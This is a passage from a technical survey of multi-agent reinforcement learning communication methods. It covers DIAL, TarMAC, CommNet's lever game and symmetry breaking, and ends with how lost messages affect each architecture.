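With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without shared parameters, and DIAL with shared parameters was the fastest. The researchers used 1,000 sample episodes to work out its signalling code. From the third day on, the light showed whether one or two different prisoners had already been in the room, which is all the next visitor needs to know.

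With four prisoners, DIAL with shared parameters did best. RIAL without shared parameters did no better than a team that could not communicate. DIAL without shared parameters did about as well as RIAL with them, so DIAL's advantage here depended on sharing parameters as well as on the gradient.

The other two tests used handwritten digits. In the colour-digit game, two agents each see a red or green digit, send one bit and choose between two actions. With $c$ for colour and $d$ for digit, agent $i$ earns

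$$r_i = 2(-1)^{a_i + c_i + d_k} + (-1)^{a_i + d_i + c_k},$$

where $k$ is the other agent, and the team receives the sum for both. If each agent reports whether its digit is odd or even, the other can always make the first term +2. The second term then averages 0, so the team averages 4. If both report colour, the team averages only 2. A colour code is better than silence, and a team that has settled on one has to change how it sends and how it reads to reach the better code. DIAL did much better than RIAL, which fluctuated around poor codes of this kind.

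In the multi-step game, each agent sends one bit per step and must guess the other's digit after five steps. The last bit arrives too late to use, which leaves four bits for ten digits. The agents receive a reward only at the end. RIAL failed to learn, while DIAL with shared parameters learned a binary code for the digits and reached optimal performance. This game used a lower $\sigma$ of 0.5.

### What DIAL assumes

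Using one agent's error to update another's weights is easy in a simulator but may be impossible if the agents belong to different owners or have to learn after deployment. Eccles and colleagues object that such training "effectively models multiple agents as a single entity".

The network looks up each agent's index in a learned table, so a network trained for four agents has no entry for a fifth. The teams had two to four agents, and each agent was tested only with the partners it had trained with.

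DIAL also assumes a message at every step and needs the whole episode to trace errors back. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had to modify it for a maze where messages get through only from certain phone booths. The sender knows which of two exits is correct, and the receiver must leave by it. A separate method first led the agents to a working booth, and DIAL then trained on stored episodes in which a message had got through. Without DIAL, the receiver had to guess the exit.

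### Later comparisons

DIAL has not always outperformed reward-trained messages. In *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, Villanger and Bojesen (2023) trained pairs of agents with and without gradients between them, 30 runs each. In one game, an agent guides its partner towards a hidden sequence of symbols. When the reward trained the messages, adding the gradient raised the score only from 0.778 to 0.780 out of 1. When the researchers replaced this reward training with a term that spreads the messages apart, adding the gradient raised the score from 0.803 to 0.958.

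Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, limited every method to 2 bits per decision and ran each 25 times, using a policy-gradient algorithm instead of Q-learning. In one task, a drone sees which of four sectors holds the goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. RIAL succeeded 99.8% of the time, and a version of DIAL with four learned codes succeeded 98.3% of the time. In a harder task, two robot arms move a shared object, and only one of them has the target's location. The DIAL version succeeded 56.2% of the time, which was not statistically better than the 49.4% reached with no communication, while RIAL reached 69.1%. A hand-written 2-bit code reached 93.6%, so 2 bits were enough for the task.

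Chauhan and Bera then restarted the DIAL version with a receiver that had already learned to act on the hand-written code, and success rose to 85.7%. The channel could carry a good code and training could preserve it, but training from scratch had rarely found one. Part of the rise may have come from the trained movements the restarted agents also inherited, or from their having twice as much training in total. Still, the result fits the two-agent example. In DIAL, the gradient on a message is the receiver's error times the slope of its reaction to the message, so a receiver that barely reacts to messages gives the sender almost no training signal.

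The gradient may also be part of the problem. *RAVEN* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that discrete channels limit methods like DIAL because training has to replace the missing derivative with a biased substitute. In its two-agent navigation task, messages added 9.82 points of return when the researchers built the code by exhaustive search and then froze it. Learning a code of the same size through the channel lost 5.04 of those points. The researchers did not run DIAL itself on this task.

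DIAL is harder to train when agents do not share a network. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023) gave each agent its own network and let only gradients pass between them. On a traffic junction, a hunting game and a search for a goal, DIAL did worse than a method that trains messages without using the reward, by making messages from the same stretch of an episode similar. Adding DIAL's gradient to that method lowered its results on two of the three tasks and did not improve the third. The researchers, who include DIAL's first author, suspect the cause is a "high-variance optimization that is difficult to stabilize".

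*Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) uses DIAL to defend a simulated computer network, with one agent per subnet and one-bit messages. It compares DIAL with QMIX, a method without messages that uses the state of the whole network. In a simple game where the defenders' sensors caught half the threats, DIAL had a slightly lower average return than QMIX (−8.2 against −7.3), and its agents did not settle on a consistent code. On a larger network with more possible actions, DIAL's average return was much higher (−26.4 against −43.4).

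It is unclear how much of that lead came from the content of the messages. In the larger game, receiving a message also allowed a defender to analyse a machine, which it could otherwise do only after detecting a threat itself. The researchers did not report a test of DIAL with the messages switched off.

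## TarMAC: receivers weight messages by relevance

TarMAC, short for "targeted multi-agent communication", changes how the receiver combines messages, whereas DIAL changed how the sender learns. Das, Gervet and colleagues return to continuous messages like CommNet's, but each receiver takes a weighted average of them and sets the weights itself. They illustrate the need for this with a search-and-rescue team, in which a message about smoke in the kitchen is useful to a firefighter but almost meaningless to a bomb-defuser.

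### From message to weight

Each agent runs a recurrent network whose hidden state, or memory, holds 128 numbers. A message travels in four steps:

1. Sender $i$ computes two lists of numbers from its hidden state and broadcasts both. The signature $k_i$ (16 numbers) encodes what kind of receiver the message is for, and the value $v_i$ (32 numbers) is the content.
2. At the next time step, receiver $j$ computes a query $q_j$ (16 numbers) from its own hidden state. The query encodes what would be useful to it now.
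3. The receiver takes the dot product of its query with every signature, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It divides each score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a signature, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_n \exp(q_j \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}$$

4. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and feeds the result into its network: $c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i$.

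Softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. This kind of weighting, called attention, is also central to the transformer networks behind large language models.

Suppose each signature has only two numbers, one for the west–east road and one for the north–south road, though learned signatures have no such labels. Car 4 is driving from west to east, and its query is (3, 0). It receives three messages, each with a single number as its value.

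| Sender | Signature | Value | Dot product | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 6 | 4.24 | 69.6 | 0.88 |
| Car 2 | (0, 2) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Car 3 | (1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 2.12 | 8.3 | 0.11 |

Car 4's input is 0.88 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) + 0.11 × 0 = 0.87. A car on the north–south road with the query (0, 3) would get −0.87 from the same three messages. A plain average would give both cars 0.

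Attention also reduces the dilution of messages that CommNet's averaging causes in large teams. If car 4 received car 1's message along with 19 others that scored zero, car 1's message would still have a weight of 0.79, compared with 0.05 under a plain average.

The example leaves out car 4's own message, which TarMAC includes in the sum. The weights must sum to 1, so without its own message an agent would have to take in other agents' messages even when none were relevant. Das and colleagues found that including the agent's own message improved performance, especially once an agent had reached its goal and only needed to stay there.

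### A second round before acting

The team can repeat the exchange before anyone moves. After the first round, each agent combines the summary it received with its hidden state,

$$h'_j = \tanh\left(W\,[c_j \,\|\, h_j]\right),$$

where $\|$ joins two lists end to end and $W$ is a learned matrix. It then computes a new signature, value and query from $h'_j$, and the agents go through the weighting again. The designer chooses the number of rounds.

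The second round lets agents respond to what they heard in the first. It is not needed to reach distant teammates, because every agent hears every other agent directly. A car that learns in the first round that the car ahead is about to stop can warn the cars behind it in the second.

### Training with a critic that sees everyone

TarMAC trains its policies by an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy. The critic is another network, which estimates the total reward to expect from the current situation and actions. TarMAC has one critic for the whole team, and it takes in every agent's hidden state and action. The policy's weights $\theta$ then follow the gradient

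$$\nabla_{\theta} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid h_i)\;\hat{Q}(h_1,\dots,h_N,a_1,\dots,a_N)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\hat Q$ is the critic's estimate. A critic that saw only one car would have to treat the other cars' actions as noise. Including those actions makes the gradient less erratic.

The critic is needed only in training. All the steps from signature to weighted sum are differentiable, so the task reward also trains the signatures, values and queries, without labels for which messages are relevant.

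### Addressing by property

A signature describes the intended receivers by their situation, so no agent needs a list of its teammates. Das and colleagues give the example of a message for "cars travelling on the west to east road" rather than for "car 2". A car that turns onto the road later forms a similar query from its own situation and picks up the message too. As with CommNet, the team can also grow without adding weights to the policy. However, a message cannot single out one of two cars with the same observations and memories, because both form the same query.

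Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, tested a related use of attention in StarCraft II battles. Agents attended to visible allies rather than messages, with weights that depended on role labels such as "support". Networks trained in three-against-three battles won 22.4% of nine-against-nine battles without further training, compared with 11.0% for the same architecture trained on the larger battles. Both figures have standard deviations of about 9 points, so the margin is uncertain, but a network that weights allies by role can evidently work in a team three times the size.

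Addressing by property doesn't require names, but it still depends on a shared convention learned in training. All TarMAC agents run one network, so their signatures and queries follow the same convention. A team trained separately might use the two positions in the example the other way round. It would do equally well on its own, because swapping the entries in every signature and query leaves all the dot products unchanged. But if one of its cars joined the first team and drove from west to east, its query would be (0, 3), and it would give 88% of the weight to the message about the wrong road.

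Maisonhaute and colleagues describe TarMAC's agents as selecting which other agents to communicate with, but Ding, Huang and Lu (2020), in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, call it a broadcast method in which agents can "turn a blind eye" to unimportant messages. Ding and colleagues are right about delivery, since every message goes to everyone. The sender can use the signature to influence how much weight its message gets, but it cannot keep the message from anyone, which matters when some receivers are rivals.

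### What the experiments measured

Das and colleagues tested TarMAC by itself on three kinds of task, and combined with another method on a fourth. In SHAPES, four agents move over a grid of coloured shapes, and each sees a 5 × 5 patch and its own coordinates. Each has to find a given colour, and the reward is the share of agents on their goals. Another task is the traffic junction used for CommNet. In House3D, four agents search a simulated house for the fireplace using only a first-person camera view, and succeed if all of them finish within half a metre of it.

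The table gives success rates in percent, with standard errors over five training runs. The CommNet results earlier were quoted with standard deviations, which are larger, so a standard error of 3.2 here corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.

| Task | No messages | Plain average | TarMAC | TarMAC, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, 30 × 30, all seek red | 95.3 ± 2.8 | 99.7 ± 0.8 | 99.8 ± 0.9 | – |
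| SHAPES, 50 × 50, all seek red | 83.6 ± 3.3 | 89.5 ± 1.4 | 89.5 ± 1.7 | – |
| SHAPES, 50 × 50, goals red, red, green, blue | 69.1 ± 4.6 | 82.4 ± 2.1 | 85.8 ± 2.5 | – |
| Junction, easy map | 84.9 ± 4.3 | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| Junction, hard map | 74.1 ± 3.9 | 78.9 ± 3.4 | 84.6 ± 3.2 | 97.1 ± 1.6 |
| House3D | 62.1 ± 5.3 | 64.3 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 1.1 | – |

For the junction task, "plain average" means CommNet and "TarMAC" means the version with one round of communication. For the other tasks, "plain average" means TarMAC without attention.

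Attention made no difference in SHAPES when all four agents wanted the same colour, as one would expect if every sighting mattered equally to every agent. When their goals differed, attention added 3.4 points, but the uncertainty in that difference was about as large. A recorded episode shows the intended behaviour more clearly. When agent 2 passed over blue, agent 4, which was looking for blue, began to give weight to agent 2's messages and later reached that spot. The researchers infer that agent 2's signature encoded the colour and its value encoded the location.

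In House3D, messages did more to speed agents up than to prevent failures. Agents took 186.5 steps on average without messages, 101.3 with plain averaging of messages and 82.5 with TarMAC.

On the hard junction map, TarMAC with one round of communication beat CommNet by 5.7 points, again not much more than the uncertainty. A second round added 12.5 points, and further rounds brought no gain. Some of the resulting 18-point lead over CommNet may come from the extra round rather than from attention, since Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, found that a second round can help CommNet just as much. In their three runs on the easy map, the second round raised CommNet from 74.8% to 99.9% and TarMAC from 78.9% to 99.5%, while roughly doubling the number of messages.

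Zhang and colleagues also kept one round and added a training term that rewards concentrating a message in fewer of its numbers. This raised TarMAC's success rate to 98.3%. One round could therefore carry enough information on that map, but TarMAC had not learned to use it well with ordinary training.

Message size mattered less than the number of communication rounds. On the hard map, Das and colleagues found that a value of one number did almost as well as a value of 64 numbers. Each message also includes a signature, which is normally 16 numbers long, so a message with a one-number value contains 17 numbers in total.

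The TarMAC paper also tests whether attention adjusts to traffic, by counting how many cars received a weight above 0.1. This count followed the number of cars on the map only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.49, or 0.53 after allowing for a delay of three steps. The measure may partly explain this, because weights sum to 1 and so no more than nine cars can be above 0.1, even when there are 20 on the map. Attention varied more clearly with location, and cars received the most weight just after their first junction and before their second.

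TarMAC has done much worse in some later comparisons. When Ding and colleagues had seven agents spread out to cover seven landmarks, TarMAC's agents covered 0.88 on average, compared with 4.25 for a method without messages. TarMAC's agents avoided collisions by hardly approaching the landmarks. The researchers suspect that TarMAC struggles when a team reward cannot be split into individual ones. In a hunting game from Pina, De Silva and Artaud's *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), TarMAC's agents earned a positive reward when the penalty for attacking prey alone was mild, but not when it was harsher. CommNet's agents succeeded at both levels.

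*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on three StarCraft II scenarios that change the units and starting positions every episode. TarMAC won 29.7%, 22.6% and 15.5% of battles, about half the rates of QMIX, which uses no messages (61.7%, 48.4% and 34.8%). Agents given all the others' observations won even less often, at 18.4%, 16.9% and 6.8%. They had more information than QMIX's agents, so the extra input probably made learning harder within the training time allowed.

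### The channel it needs

TarMAC needs a signature and a value from every agent by the next time step. At the standard sizes, a message has 48 numbers, so a car in a team of 20 receives 912 numbers from the others in one round and 1,824 in two. The second round can't start until the first ends, because an agent's new signature depends on all the messages it received in the first.

CommNet could work over a channel that delivered only the sum of the messages and the number of senders. TarMAC's receivers each apply their own weights, so they need every message separately, with its value attached to the right signature, but they do not need the sender's identity.

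*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that scoring every pair of agents takes a lot of computation in large teams. For 20 cars, the 400 scores take only 6,400 multiplications, fewer than one car's recurrent network needs for a single update. But the number of scores grows with the square of the team's size, so a team of 2,000 would need four million scores.

### Later attention-based methods

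Several successors limit who receives a message. In Ding and colleagues' method, an agent predicts which teammates in view would affect its decision and requests messages only from them. The prediction uses a teammate's ID or any other identifying feature. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes G2ANet as first deciding whether to keep each link, then weighting the messages on the links that remain.

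*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) treats the attention weights as the strengths of links in a graph and passes information along those links several times. The weights stay the same on every pass, whereas TarMAC computes new ones each round. The method can also use attention only in the critic, so the trained agents need no channel. *SCALE-COMM* (2026) also needs no messages at run time, and it uses queries to weight descriptions of tasks, such as nearby deliveries.

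Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *T2MAC*, changed both the content of messages and the way receivers merge them. An agent sends each teammate a separate message with the evidence for each of that teammate's possible actions. With $K$ actions and evidence $e^k \geq 0$ for action $k$, the belief in the action and the remaining uncertainty are

$$b^k = \frac{e^k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e^k + 1).$$

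Suppose a car can choose gas or brake, and one message contains 8 units of evidence for braking and none for gas. Then $S = 10$, the belief in braking is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2. A message with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1, and merging it with the first leaves the belief at 0.8, whereas a plain average would halve it. Merging two messages that both have a belief of 0.8 raises it to 0.96, whereas a weighted average like TarMAC's can never exceed its largest input.

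T2MAC also learns to cut links whose messages barely reduce the receiver's uncertainty. In Sun and colleagues' StarCraft II tests, it used 56% of the possible links, while TarMAC used 100%. Messages improved T2MAC's performance by 37.2%, compared with 17.0% for TarMAC. But in the more variable battles run by Bae and colleagues, T2MAC did about as well as QMIX did without messages. T2MAC's networks also have a separate output for each teammate, so it again addresses agents by index, and the networks only work for a fixed team size.

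Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, opens a link only when two agents' beliefs differ enough. Each agent's network produces a probability distribution over eight learned categories, and agent $i$ communicates with agent $j$ if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_i \,\|\, b_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} b_i(k)\log\frac{b_i(k)}{b_j(k)}$$

exceeded a threshold at the previous step. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical. Kaman compared the rule with IC3Net, in which agents learn by trial and error when to send. With ten predators searching a 20 × 20 grid for prey, the best threshold gave a success rate of 42%, against 31% for IC3Net. With five predators on a 10 × 10 grid, IC3Net did slightly better than every threshold tested. The rule also has a practical cost that the experiments leave out. An agent cannot compute the divergence without the other agent's belief,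 so the team would have to exchange eight numbers per agent at every step just to decide whether to exchange the rest.

Other recent work focuses on what messages contain. Pina and colleagues train messages to help predict the agents' next observations. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) orders the information within a message so that the first part is useful even if the rest does not arrive. Bae and colleagues have a large language model write the protocol as computer code before the agents train. This raised the win rates in their three StarCraft II scenarios to 67.9%, 58.0% and 42.2%. In a separate scenario, where agents had to infer their own positions from teammates' reports, the language model added IDs to the messages because some agents could not tell which teammates they were seeing.

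## A game played with strangers: what identities and messages each contribute

At the traffic junction, cars differ in location, route and memory as well as in ID, so it is hard to say what the IDs and the messages each contribute. The lever game removes the other differences. In each round, Sukhbaatar and colleagues draw a new team of five agents at random from a pool of 500. Each agent sees only its own ID and chooses one of five levers at the same time as the others. The round ends after this one choice, and the score is the number of different levers pulled, divided by five.

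CommNet teams scored 0.94 when trained by reward and 0.99 when trained on correct answers, averaged over 500 test rounds. The same network with its communication vector fixed at zero scored 0.59 under both kinds of training. A score of 0.94 means an average of 0.3 levers per round went unpulled, so at least 70% of rounds had no clash.

### What a silent team could score

The game's rules are simple enough to calculate what other teams would score. If five anonymous agents guess, the chance that all of them miss a given lever is (4/5)⁵, so on average they pull a share of 1 − (4/5)⁵ = 0.672 of the levers.

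IDs allow a fixed rule, such as "IDs 1 to 100 pull lever 1, IDs 101 to 200 pull lever 2", and so on. A lever then goes unpulled only if none of its 100 IDs is in the team, and the expected score is

$$1 - \binom{400}{5}\Big/\binom{500}{5} = 0.674.$$

Without messages, no team drawn from this pool can score higher on average, because splitting the IDs unevenly lowers the score and letting some agents choose at random cannot raise it. IDs therefore add only 0.002 to the average score, since an agent that knows its own ID still knows almost nothing about the other four. The same rule adds more in a smaller pool.

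| Agents in the pool | Best silent score (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.778 |
| 20 | 0.718 |
| 100 | 0.681 |
| 500 | 0.674 |
| Anonymous agents | 0.672 |

A pool of five is a permanent team. Each agent keeps its own lever, and nobody needs to send anything.

The trained silent network's 0.59 is therefore worse than guessing. The gap of 0.08 is about 13 times the standard error for 500 rounds of guessing, so chance does not explain it. Five agents who guessed among only four of the levers would score 0.61, so the network may have left out a lever or chosen some more often than others. The result is especially odd for the network trained on correct answers, because those answers ranked the agents by ID, and the best guess at an agent's rank from its ID alone gives the balanced rule above. The paper does not explain the low score, and poor training seems the most likely cause. Messages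 raised the score by 0.35 over the trained silent network, but by only 0.27 over the best possible silent team.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, reran the game with pools of 20 and 100 agents and a different training algorithm. Their silent agents scored close to the guessing level, which also suggests that the 0.59 score resulted from how one baseline was trained and is not a limit of silent play.

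### Sorting by ID

With messages, agents can compare IDs. For the supervised version, Sukhbaatar and colleagues assigned levers in ascending order of ID. In a team with IDs 412, 37, 268, 91 and 305, agent 37 should pull lever 1, 91 lever 2, 268 lever 3, 305 lever 4 and 412 lever 5. To find its lever, an agent only needs to know how many of the other four have lower IDs.

CommNet gives each agent only the average of the others' messages, but that average can carry the number of agents with lower IDs. Suppose every agent sends a list of 500 entries, with a 1 at each position higher than its own ID and a 0 everywhere else. Agent 268 reads position 268 of the average. Agents 37 and 91 sent a 1 there and agents 305 and 412 sent a 0, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by 4, the number of messages, gives 2, so two agents have lower IDs and agent 268 pulls lever 3. This code is only an illustration.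 CommNet's hidden states had 128 numbers, so the trained agents must have used a more compact one. The network also feeds each agent's original encoding into every module, which keeps its own ID available for the comparison.

The supervised team's network learned to represent the order of the IDs. Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted its hidden states, which changed smoothly from low IDs to high ones, and they infer that the agents were communicating their IDs. The network had to learn this order because it looks up each ID in a table with a separate row of numbers for every agent, and before training the rows for 37 and 38 are no more alike than those for 37 and 412. But the plot covers only the supervised team, whose training answers were already sorted by ID. The team trained by reward could have used any rule that sends five agents to five levers, and the paper does not analyse how it reached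 0.94.

Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, trained CommNet by reward on a smaller version of the lever game, with three levers and IDs from 0 to 9. The reward counted only agents whose lever matched their rank. If agents 8, 3 and 5 pulled levers 0, 1 and 1, only agent 5 had pulled the right lever, so the team scored 1/3. The trained agents pulled the levers in the right order more than 95% of the time, and their messages clustered by ID. So CommNet can learn to sort from a reward alone, at least when the reward depends on a particular order.

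Agents can need longer messages to learn to send an ID than the ID itself requires. Seven bits are enough to name one of 100 agents, but in Li and colleagues' rerun, teams limited to bit strings generally did better with longer strings, and the best of them used 32 bits. Teams with real-valued messages did better still. The agents in these tests also received attention weights, which are real numbers computed from everyone's IDs, so even teams with short strings had some information beyond their bits.

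### Why messages alone do not break the tie

Suppose the five agents have no IDs. With the same network and the same input, they stay identical however many rounds of messages they exchange, and they arrive at the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_5$ for the five levers. If each agent then draws its lever independently, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left[1-(1-p_k)^5\right] \;\le\; 1-\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^5 = 0.672,$$

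which is the guessing score again. If each agent takes its most probable lever instead, all five pull the same one and score 0.2. Attention does not change this. The argument does assume that the messages contain no randomness. Agents that drew their messages at random from a set of symbols could end up with different ones, and that would break the tie.

The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved a result of this kind in 1980 for networks of identical processors that have to choose a leader. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, summarize her argument with a ring of four. Processors on opposite sides of the ring can stay in the same state throughout. If one marks itself as the leader, the one opposite does the same at the same time, so the ring either gets two leaders or never finishes. If every processor has a unique ID, the problem is easy, since the one with the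 highest ID can lead.

Sameness between agents can also hamper learning. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removing the agents' IDs made their updates larger and noisier, and the agents failed to coordinate. The study attributes this to the complete symmetry between their policies.

### Random numbers in place of IDs

Itai and Rodeh solve this by giving each processor its own random number generator. In each round of their simplest method, each of the $a$ remaining processors becomes a candidate with probability $1/a$. If there is exactly one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they continue to the next round, and if there are none, all $a$ processors try again. In a large ring, this takes about 2.44 rounds on average.

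The lever game needs five different roles instead of one leader, and agents can settle those too by exchanging random strings and sorting them like IDs. For strings of $k$ bits, *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* proves that the probability of $n$ identical agents all choosing different actions out of $n$ is at most

$$\frac{2^k(2^k-1)\cdots(2^k-n+1)}{2^{nk}},$$

which is also the probability that their strings all differ, so sorting achieves the best possible result. For five agents, this comes to 21% with 3 bits, 96% with 8 bits and 99.98% with 16.

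The same study tested this on a stricter game, in which a team succeeds only if all its agents choose different actions. With two agents and two actions, standard methods without random numbers never succeeded when agents took their most probable action, and succeeded half the time when they sampled. With three agents and three actions, the sampled rate fell to 22%, the same as guessing. The study's own method, which ranks agents by random numbers they have shared, succeeded every time in both games. One other method also did so. Its agents choose in a fixed order, each conditioning on the earlier choices, so an agent's place in the order works as an ID.

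The agents have to compare their random numbers, since noise alone was not enough. Replacing the ranking with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, brought success back down to the guessing rate.

Training may not find a solution even when the method can express it. With five agents and five actions, guessing succeeds in only 3.8% of rounds, and the method failed to learn even with extra rewards to guide it. CommNet's lever game gives partial credit for three or four different levers, which may partly explain why CommNet learned it with five agents.

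Morris and colleagues prove that either unique IDs or random noise in the observations allows a communicating team to assign any set of actions to otherwise identical agents. In practice, neither worked best in every case. The table below gives the average number of steps in their drone search when the drones always took their most probable action. The noise made up 75% of each observation.

| Method | No IDs or noise | Random noise | Unique IDs |
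|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 13.8 | 12.6 | 9.6 |
| TarMAC | 13.7 | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| IC3Net | 13.3 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

IDs probably helped more than noise because they stay the same. A drone with a fixed ID can keep searching in one direction, whereas noise changes at every step and gives it no lasting role. Noise can also hinder learning. In a hunting task where the agents could already be told apart, CommNet's success rate fell from 88% to 48% when noise made up a quarter of the observation, but was 91% with IDs.

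In a task where ten robots push boxes, the order reversed for most methods, and a quarter share of noise generally gave better and more stable results than IDs. CommNet was an exception, clearing slightly more boxes with IDs (83%) than with noise (80%). Morris and colleagues suspect that agents overfit to particular IDs, learning what "robot 3" should do instead of a rule that works for any robot. Noise prevents this because no agent keeps the same number.

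The random numbers must also come from separate sources. Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021), in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, studied identical processors that post anonymous messages to a common board. The processors can eventually choose a leader if and only if at least one of them has a random source that it shares with no other. Two processors with the same source remain identical forever. In the lever game, such a pair would always pull the same lever, which limits the team's score to 0.8. Real computers can have this problem because they produce "random" numbers with deterministic programs. The paper cites a case in which more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same security keys.

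If each processor has a private line to every other and can tell its own lines apart, the group can elect a leader even when no processor has a source of its own. For example, five processors could do this if two shared one source and the other three shared another. Each of the two pairs with one of the three, which leaves one processor unmatched. In general, the group sizes must have no common divisor greater than 1. CommNet's average, like the common board, does not reveal who sent what, so agents that rely on it cannot use this method.

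### How far the players are strangers

Training ran for 50,000 batches of 64 rounds, or 3.2 million rounds. About 255 billion teams of five can be drawn from the pool, so training covered at most about one in 80,000 of them, and the 500 test rounds almost certainly used only new teams. The agents had therefore learned a general rule rather than memorizing what to do in each team.

The individual agents were much less new to one another.

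| Group | Expected meetings in training (calculated) |
|---|---|
| One agent | 32,000 rounds |
| A given pair | 257 |
| A given three | 1.5 |
| A given team of five | 0.00001 |

These meetings shaped the network's weights, including the row of numbers for each ID, but the agents keep no record of them. Each test round is a one-shot encounter between agents that trained together for a long time.

The game also prevents agents from benefiting from repetition. Alpern and Reyniers (2002), in *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem*, analysed agents who have neither IDs nor messages but remain in the same group between rounds and see how many agents are in each place. An agent that is alone stays where it is, and the others choose at random among the places that do not hold exactly one agent. Starting from random positions, five agents spread out over five places in 2.5 further rounds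 on average, compared with 25 if everyone chose afresh each time. Applying this rule to the levers would raise the calculated average score from 0.672 in the first round to 0.825 in the second.

In that setting, where the agents happen to land in one round can determine their roles in the next. If three agents land in one place and two in another, the three can spread out over the empty places while the two choose between the occupied ones. Alpern and Reyniers calculate that this reduces the expected wait from 3.5 rounds to 2.4. The agents do not need to recognise one another, but they need a second round with the same group, which the lever game does not allow because it replaces the team after each round.

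CommNet's score of 0.94 depends on two kinds of identity. Each agent needs an ID different from its teammates', because two agents with the same ID would behave identically and clash. The agents also need to come from the same training run, so that they encode and compare IDs in the same way. They do not need to recognise a partner from an earlier round.

The pool is also closed to new agents, because the table has no row for an agent numbered 501. A designer could add a row of random numbers, but the other four agents would not have learned where to place the newcomer in their order. Even if they still chose four different levers and the newcomer guessed, the average score would be only 0.84, and the newcomer's meaningless message could well disrupt their choices too.

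Random numbers would remove the need for a table. A newcomer could replace a teammate, draw its own number and join the sorting immediately. Adding it as an extra player might not work, because the method that ranks agents by random numbers failed in every round when trained with two agents and tested with three. The newcomer would also need a copy of the team's network, or at least the same sorting convention. If it sorted from high to low while the others sorted from low to high, it would clash with a teammate in four rounds out of five.

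## What happens when messages are lost, late or absent

The equations of CommNet, DIAL and TarMAC have no term for a message that does not arrive, so the designer has to decide what the receiving network reads in its place. That choice affects how much harm a lost message does.

### One lost message in each architecture

The following comparison is a derivation from the equations, with invented numbers, and not a measurement.

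When a message is missing, a CommNet receiver can average only the messages that arrived or count the missing one as zero. The three cars in the earlier example have hidden states of 2, 4 and 6. Car 2 subtracts the average of the other two states from its own state of 4 and goes if the result is positive.

| What car 2 receives | Average of arrivals | Car 2 | Average with the gap as zero | Car 2 |
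|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both messages | 4 | waits | 4 | waits |
| Only car 3's | 6 | waits | 3 | goes |
| Only car 1's | 2 | goes | 1 | goes |

Car 3 has received all its messages and goes in every case, so whenever car 2 goes too, the cars may collide.

In a team of $J$ agents, let $c$ be the full average and $h_k$ the missing message. The average changes by

$$\frac{c-h_k}{J-2} \;\text{ (arrivals only)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad -\frac{h_k}{J-1} \;\text{ (gap as zero)}.$$

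The first error can go in either direction and tends to cancel out over many random losses. The second always pulls the average towards zero. If 20% of messages are lost, the average shrinks to about 80% of its proper size. At the traffic junction, most of CommNet's learned messages were close to zero, so a lost warning looks like a message from a car with nothing to report.

The same problem is worse for DIAL's receivers. If the input records a missing bit as 0, loss can turn a 1 into a 0 but not the reverse. If the sender uses both equally often and the channel loses 20% of bits, one in six of the 0s that the receiver reads was sent as a 1.

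In the game where agents report a digit with four bits, ordinary binary code would get the digit 0 (0000) through every time. The digit 7 (0111) would get through 51% of the time, because all three 1s must arrive, and the average over all ten digits is 73%. The receiver also can't detect a lost bit, since a 7 that loses its last bit becomes 0110, which is a valid 6.

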